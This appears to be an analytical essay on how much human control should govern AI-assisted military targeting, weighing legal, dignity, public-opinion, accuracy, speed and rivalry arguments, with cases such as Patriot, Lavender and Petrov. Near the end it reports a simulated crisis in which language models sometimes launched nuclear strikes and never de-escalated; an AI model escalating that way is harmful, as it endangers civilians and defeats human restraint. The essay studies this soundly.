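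The law requires only "feasible" precautions, so an army might argue that it had no time for more. Human Rights Watch replies that an army cannot use time pressure to excuse missing precautions if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. Armies that value speed will probably resist this interpretation, but it is sensible because otherwise an attacker could weaken its own duties by buying faster software.

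The legal argument supports a fixed rule that people who can test the evidence must judge whether an attack is lawful. This rule follows from duties that already bind every commander. The law is less clear on whether they must judge each target separately or may set conditions for a group of attacks. The presumption in favour of individual review is strong for planned strikes on stationary targets and weaker for defence against incoming rockets.

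### Killing on a machine's output

An attack can seem to wrong the person it kills even when it is lawful and the people responsible for it are known. The dignity argument is an attempt to explain why. Software can calculate that a man probably belongs to an armed group, but it cannot grasp what his death would mean to him or to anyone else. If he is killed because of that calculation, nobody has considered whether he in particular should die.

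*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes two claims in the literature. The status claim is that nobody should reduce a person to an object of calculation. The agency claim is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from the deliberation of accountable people.

Older weapons are a problem for the dignity argument. A landmine cannot understand death either, and artillery crews fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there. Human killers may also act from hatred or boredom. It is hard to see why being killed by a carefully designed targeting program is a worse indignity than being killed by a careless gunner.

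Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that somebody chose the gunner's target for reasons, and that the shell only carried out the choice. This reply works, but by the same reasoning, purely human practices in which nobody thinks about the people who will die, such as shelling a district to meet a quota, also violate dignity. The argument is therefore an objection to a way of choosing whom to kill, whether or not AI is involved.

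Whether the objection applies to decision support, where a person always decides, depends on whose reasons lead to the attack. If software finds 12 intercepted messages, and an analyst reads them and concludes that their author commands a rocket unit, the reasons are hers, though she can be wrong about them in the way people are. An officer might instead receive a name and a score and spend 20 seconds checking that the target is male, as an Israeli source described with Lavender. The officer still makes the final decision, but the score is the only reason this man dies instead of his neighbour, so on the agency claim this is hardly better than using an autonomous weapon.

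In a statement of 13 November, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, warned of a dystopia in which algorithmic profiling turns target selection into an automated "factory of targets" (Council of Europe, *AI in conflict*, 2026). According to Ancsy (2026) in *Európa Tanács*, he said that life-and-death decisions must continue to rest on human judgement, responsibility and accountability. He wants states to write meaningful human control over the use of force into law, but accepts that responsible use of AI may help protect civilians.

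The dignity argument applies most directly when software marks individual people. It has little bearing on a program that nominates an unmanned radar as a target. The children in Minab were wronged by the failure to check the building, which the legal argument already covers. A peace mission that ranks villages by danger does not necessarily insult the villagers, since hospitals also rank patients to help them.

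Dignity provides a stronger reason than the other arguments for a fixed rule that nobody may attack a person whom software has marked unless someone has examined the reasons in that person's case. If it is wrong to kill a person on a score alone, a more accurate score does not make it right. But this argument depends on a moral premise that many people reject, and a government that cares only about the number of civilian deaths will see no reason to accept it. For other uses of decision support, dignity supports at most a presumption.

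### What publics and allies accept

Under Additional Protocol I, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases the treaty does not cover. Lawyers disagree about how much this clause adds to the other rules, but it gives public opinion some standing in the debate. Public opinion also matters because governments need public support to fight a long war.

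For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, the month before the war with Iran began. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
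|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system lowest of all. But every average was above 4, the middle of the scale, except the autonomous lethal system's in the United Kingdom, which was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so an autonomous weapon for attack would probably have scored lower.

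General attitudes to AI mattered most. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses overall. The figure for hawkish views on military force was 0.17. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support (−0.01), but people who held that view were clearly less willing to accept the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, possibly because they feared that rivals would use it. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

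These results help the case against weapons that kill without supervision more than the case for strict control over decision support. Respondents broadly accepted AI that identifies targets for air strikes. But the question did not specify how long anyone would spend checking those targets, and many respondents may have assumed a careful review. They might answer differently after Minab, or if they knew about a 20-second check.

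The survey also covered only nine publics, leaving out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, and did not measure the views of allied governments. An ally might withhold intelligence or the use of its bases if it thought software was choosing targets without proper review. But support among governments for voluntary declarations on military AI has been falling, so an army that relaxed its rules might face little diplomatic backlash.

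International bodies take a firmer position. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). The title of her speech is broad enough to include software that only advises. A month earlier, the ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) had called on states to set rules for autonomous weapons specifically.

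Public acceptance can support only a presumption in favour of human control, because opinion can change. If people came to trust targeting software more than officers, this argument would favour removing the officers. The presumption is stronger for peace missions, which depend on the host state's consent and on residents' willingness to talk to them. Residents who believe a machine decides which villages the mission protects may stop calling with warnings, even if the machine is usually right.

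## Arguments from accuracy, speed and rivalry

Targeting software may become more accurate than the officers who review it, and on some tasks it may be already. An approval step could then cause more deaths than it prevents. People who make this argument want the amount of human control to depend on its results, and seldom want to abolish it everywhere. They also point to the speed of modern attacks and to rivals who may not show the same restraint.

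### When a veto saves lives

A reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one. The earlier formula for wrong approvals counts only the first mistake. To count both, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct ones she rejects. H is the number of people a mistaken strike kills. L is the number who die if the army leaves a real target alone, for example because a rocket launcher survives and fires. For each recommendation, on average:

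lives the veto saves = e × c × H

lives the veto costs = (1 − e) × f × L

Suppose, as an illustration, that software recommends 1,000 strikes and 5 per cent are wrong. Each wrong strike would kill four people, and each correct one would destroy a launcher that would otherwise kill one. A reviewer rejects 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Although she is four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, she saves 80 lives by stopping 20 wrong strikes, while the 95 launchers she spares kill 95 people.

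| Case | Mistaken strikes stopped | Correct strikes lost | Lives saved | Lives lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 95 | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Reviewer rejects only 4% of correct recommendations | 20 | 38 | 80 | 38 | +42 |
| Software is wrong only 2% of the time | 8 | 98 | 32 | 98 | −66 |
| Starting case, but a second look confirms four in five of the rejected correct targets in time | 20 | 19 | 80 | 19 | +61 |

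The veto helps only if:

c ÷ f > ((1 − e) ÷ e) × (L ÷ H)

In the starting case, the reviewer would have to be at least 4.75 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one for her review to save lives overall. If the software's error rate falls to 2 per cent, she would have to be about 12 times as likely. A reviewer who used to save lives may therefore cause more deaths overall once the software improves, even if she is as good at her job as before.

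As the last row shows, most correct targets survive the review if a rejected file is sent back for a newer image instead of being closed. There is time to do this for a warehouse, but not for a launcher that will fire in two minutes.

L is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on a forecast of what an enemy would have done. Strikes on correct targets kill bystanders too. If each strike kills one bystander and saves one life on average, L is zero, and wrongly rejecting such a strike causes no net loss of life. An army that uses this calculation to justify removing reviewers should have to show how it arrived at its value for L.

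### What experiments show about people and AI together

The best evidence on whether people improve on AI comes from outside the armed forces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

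An earlier analysis by the same researchers, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), separated the cases by whether people or the AI performed better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

An experiment on lie detection shows how accuracy can fall when people make the final decision. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a good model was right 90 per cent of the time, but people who saw its predictions before deciding were right only 76 per cent of the time. People who saw a weak model's predictions were right 57 per cent of the time, which was not a significant improvement on the model alone.

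Some reviewers improve on an algorithm's advice even when the average reviewer does not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, reports that judges often override the software's advice, and that in one case some judges outperformed it. An army could look for officers with this ability by planting errors in the software's advice and recording who catches them.

The accuracy argument therefore holds if the software is more accurate than the reviewer and she has only the information it had, because her veto would then probably make decisions worse. But a model that processed the false Minab entry without error would still have nominated a school, while a person with a newer image or a telephone could have discovered the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better where they handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the comparison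 cannot show that dividing the task caused the better results. The finding applies better to a reviewer who checks separate evidence than to one who second-guesses the software's label.

No one has shown that the software is more accurate in war, either. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie (2026) found no evidence that AI-enabled targeting is reducing civilian deaths. They add that the available evidence suggests it is increasing them. That is harder to establish, because the number of strikes and the army's tolerance for civilian harm also affected the death toll in Gaza.

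### Missile defence

Almost everyone accepts ballistic missile defence as one exception to individual human approval. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. If the system had to wait for approval, the missile would often land first.

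American policy defines the exception narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, exempts supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles from senior review only if they attack objects, not people, and only to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". A further clause covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, which carry no crew, so the exception is a little wider than the defence of human life.

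Automation in this setting still causes friendly-fire deaths. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements against supposed ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Human decisions have produced similar accidents. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, under repeated missile and drone attack in the Red Sea, fired on two American fighters returning to their carrier. One missile hit its target, and the two crew members ejected. The other passed within a plane's length or two of the second fighter. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link had been down for much of the evening, that its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was unreliable, and that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us" before anyone with the power to halt the engagement did so.

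Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, but mostly blamed the commanding officer's decision to fire. In March 2026 three American F-15s went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*), which would mean that a pilot, not an automatic launcher, shot them down by mistake.

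Keeping a person in the loop thus doesn't always prevent air defence accidents, but these cases don't show that machines do better. In both the Patriot and the Gettysburg accidents, the decision to fire, whether a person or a machine made it, was based on bad information about which aircraft were friendly.

### Does the exception extend to planned strikes?

In missile defence, the enemy's attack determines how much time there is to decide, the target is an object, and doing nothing may kill the people below. A planned strike on a building has none of these features. The attacker chooses the time, people may be inside, and the building will still be there if the strike is delayed by a few hours. Küsters and Conradie make the same point about the school in Minab and the reported errors in Gaza, arguing that what prevented a review was not urgency but the failure to organise the work to support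 one.

Headquarters can also create artificial urgency. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that by 2024 the stated goal for Maven was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person. That implies a staff of 20. A staff of 200 could meet the same goal with 12 minutes for each decision.

A mobile launcher about to fire on a town falls between these cases. The argument for speed is serious here, because the officer with 90 seconds to decide may not be able to take longer. But the launcher may be among lorries and houses, where a mistake is much more likely than in the upper atmosphere. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, makes this distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat.

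In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire that wounded two of his own men, after his snipers, his machine-gunners and intercepted enemy radio traffic all seemed to agree. He does not claim that people judge well in such conditions, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome. His experience is as much an argument for better decision support as for keeping the decision with a person.

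### Rivals who may not hold back

Even a useful review takes time, and an enemy may skip it. The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and orders officials to treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team defending a similar approach called technological inferiority the gravest danger. That team argued that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. Both teams wanted fast development, but they disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would lead to escalation.

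These are arguments for adopting AI quickly. Whether they also justify dropping the approval step depends on how much that step slows an army down, and the American strategy gives no example of a battle lost because of the delay from checking a target. For a list of fixed sites, much of the burden is paying more reviewers. In fast-moving ground combat, the burden could be much greater, particularly if both sides find each other's guns within minutes.

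Küsters and Conradie favour strict human control but take the problem seriously. They use the game-theory term "cheap talk" for a promise that the other side cannot check. If Western armies review every target and nobody can verify it, those armies bear the disadvantages, while China and Russia have no new reason to do the same. Küsters and Conradie therefore consider such limits strategically defensible only together with verifiable international commitments.

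Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. An inspector can count missiles, but two computers with the same chips and the same code can behave quite differently, depending on how engineers trained the models. Küsters and Conradie examine four partial solutions:

- Developers could publish the results of standard tests in military scenarios, though they could stage them.
- Governments could track advanced chips and the electricity data centres use. This limits what a rival can build but reveals nothing about how its officers approve strikes.
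- States could report AI-related targeting errors to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for dangerous encounters at sea in 1972. Armies would have every reason to keep the worst cases quiet.
- An independent body could inspect a standard layer of restrictions in each military system, but an army might disable that layer once the inspectors had left.

Under any of these schemes, inspectors could have trouble telling an army that complies from one that cheats. Human approval adds another difficulty, because an inspector who found a signature on every file would still not know whether anyone had read the files.

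Küsters and Conradie also propose a narrower test of whether investigators can reconstruct afterwards how a system's output led to an attack. A treaty could ban systems that don't leave enough evidence to do this. This seems more promising than defining autonomy, and a state could meet the requirement without giving a rival its targeting records during a war. But the state would probably keep those records closed until long after the fighting, so the rival would have little reassurance during the war.

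There is a tension in Küsters and Conradie's argument. They say that avoiding errors conserves munitions, improves operations and protects an army's credibility, and that these benefits strongly offset the drawbacks of the friction. If so, careful review benefits an army overall, and the army should want it whatever its rivals do. Verification is needed only for the part of the review whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and nobody knows how large that part is. They also hold that the duty to avoid unlawful civilian deaths does not depend on an adversary's conduct.

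Rivals do share some interests. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI "notification mechanism" so that it and China could warn each other of incidents that threaten national security, as reported in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, called geopolitical competition a serious obstacle to regulation but said that concern about the risks was growing among the major powers too. Such a warning system might stop an accident from becoming a war, but neither government would learn from it whether the other's reviewers had enough time.

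### Exceptions that spread

A government could accept that human review sometimes leads to deaths and still want a rule without exceptions. It would be precommitting, or binding itself in advance, because it expects to judge badly under pressure.

Patriot is a well-documented example of an exception that grew into general reliance. The army introduced the system in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and Hawley found in his early research that it was too brittle for the crowded skies where Patriot worked. In 1991 crews switched it on to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. That was a reasonable exception, but the army came home "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it, and began to rely on the mode. He warned against this in 1992, without success.

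After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders kept the automation but had crews hold their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F/A-18.

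It is not inevitable that an exception will spread. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. One case over two decades is good evidence that a sensible exception can become a habit, but it does not show how often that happens.

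Precommitment also blocks the exceptions that would have been right. Suppose commanders in a long war would waive the rule 20 times, correctly in five cases and wrongly in 15. If each correct waiver saves ten lives and each wrong one loses five, a rule that nobody can waive saves 75 lives and loses 50. With ten waivers of each kind, it saves 50 and loses 100. As with the reviewer's veto, the result depends on how well somebody under pressure can tell the two kinds of case apart.

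### Measuring accuracy during a war

An army that ties human control to results needs to know the results. To be 95 per cent confident that software errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, testers need about 300 cases without a single error:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

To show an error rate below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases. For each case, somebody has to establish what the target really was, which after an air strike may mean identifying bodies in enemy territory. The American strategy calls for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Testers would have to check 100 cases a day to finish in that time, and the next model might then replace the one they had checked.

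Armies can and should test on old files with known answers instead, but those files do not contain deceptions the enemy has yet to try. The strategy also lists testing and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and Hegseth said the department now treats barriers there as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Faster testing could produce more data, but if it means less testing, the department will have weaker grounds for trusting the software just when it wants to trust it more. This is the best-supported argument for a fixed rule, because it rests on arithmetic and on the department's own instructions.

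### One error, many strikes

If 20 analysts each assess one grain store, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for an arms depot, they will make one mistake on average. A single model that assesses all 20, with a 5 per cent chance of having learned the wrong feature, has the same average. But the model will get either none or all of them wrong, while the analysts will almost never all be wrong. The army can stop after hitting the first grain store if it checks each result before the next strike, but not if it attacks all 20 in the first hour.

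There is little field evidence of machines repeating the same error. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing “Fratricide”* (2005) reported that Patriot systems had misidentified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as enemy missiles. The two errors look alike but may have had different causes, since Hawley traces the second to radar interference. People also repeat one another's errors, as the reviewers who left the Minab entry unchanged did. And engineers can correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 20 analysts. The danger is real in principle, but it is a more direct reason to limit how many strikes may follow from one untested pattern than to require a signature on each strike.

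### Petrov and the value of delay

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported the launch of American missiles. Relations with the West were very tense, in part because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

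Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts the common claim that Petrov saved the world. On his website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), he praises Petrov's decision but points out that the claim assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, as the United States was. Podvig does not think the Soviets were. The alert also went automatically to higher command centres, so Petrov could not have ordered or prevented a launch alone. Chatham House claims more modestly that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the launch system for an order.

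Petrov's case supports human judgement about warnings but does not prove that one officer's delay prevented a war. He correctly judged the alarm false because he trusted his instinct and knew from experience that the warning system was patchy. An officer without that knowledge could have had the same few minutes and passed the alarm on as genuine. The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship likewise used their time to re-examine the evidence.

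Software might handle a crisis worse than Petrov did. Küsters and Conradie describe a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models sometimes launched strategic nuclear attacks and never chose to accommodate their opponent or withdraw. The models were older than today's, and a simulation is a poor guide to a real crisis, but the result is a good reason not to assume that software would act with restraint.

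### Between a fixed rule and full discretion

Many specialists would vary control with the stakes and the time available. A graded scheme might look like this:

| Situation | Who sets the deadline | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a base | The enemy | Set limits beforehand, supervise and halt the system if necessary |
| Mobile launcher about to fire | Mostly the enemy | Set conditions beforehand, with one officer checking a live image |
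| Planned strike on a building | The attacker | Judge each target on recent evidence from outside the software |
| Warning about a village in a peace operation | The armed group | Answer within a fixed time, with power to send a patrol without any alarm |

Another way to grade control is by the software's confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking, giving people only the cases where the AI had low confidence. When people saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on cases the AI had got right, and did not fall on those it had got wrong. The method saves a lot of work, but it would not have protected the school, because software can have full confidence in a false record.

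Grading also gives power to whoever assigns the grade. A commander in a hurry could call a planned strike time-critical. The scheme is safer if the grade depends on facts an auditor can check later, such as whether the target could move.

A second position sets a minimum and leaves the details open. For every planned strike, someone with the power to refuse it might have to examine one recent source independent of the nomination, and the system would keep a record that nobody can alter. Headquarters could still decide how recent the source must be and how many reviewers to assign. Küsters and Conradie also want a minimum review period, although a forced delay did not help people find rare targets in the experiments described earlier. The minimum needs numbers, because otherwise a seven-year-old source could count as recent. For stationary targets, it resembles the last row of the veto table,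 where a second look saves lives because little is lost by waiting.

The third position replaces the human approver with standards the software must meet. Trump's 2026 memorandum goes partway by making its AI standards a contract term, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. Standards suit missile defence, where engineers can fire test missiles and see whether the interceptor hits. They are much less suitable for target nomination, because the correct answer is often unknown and the enemy changes its behaviour. An army that dismissed its reviewers while the software was accurate might also have no competent reviewers to bring back when accuracy fell.

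Some targeting questions have no answer that a test can score. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful attack on a correctly identified commander can still divide a coalition or turn a district against the troops who depend on it for information. Summers wants allied governments to agree now, before they fully integrate AI decision-support systems, on which judgements must stay with people.
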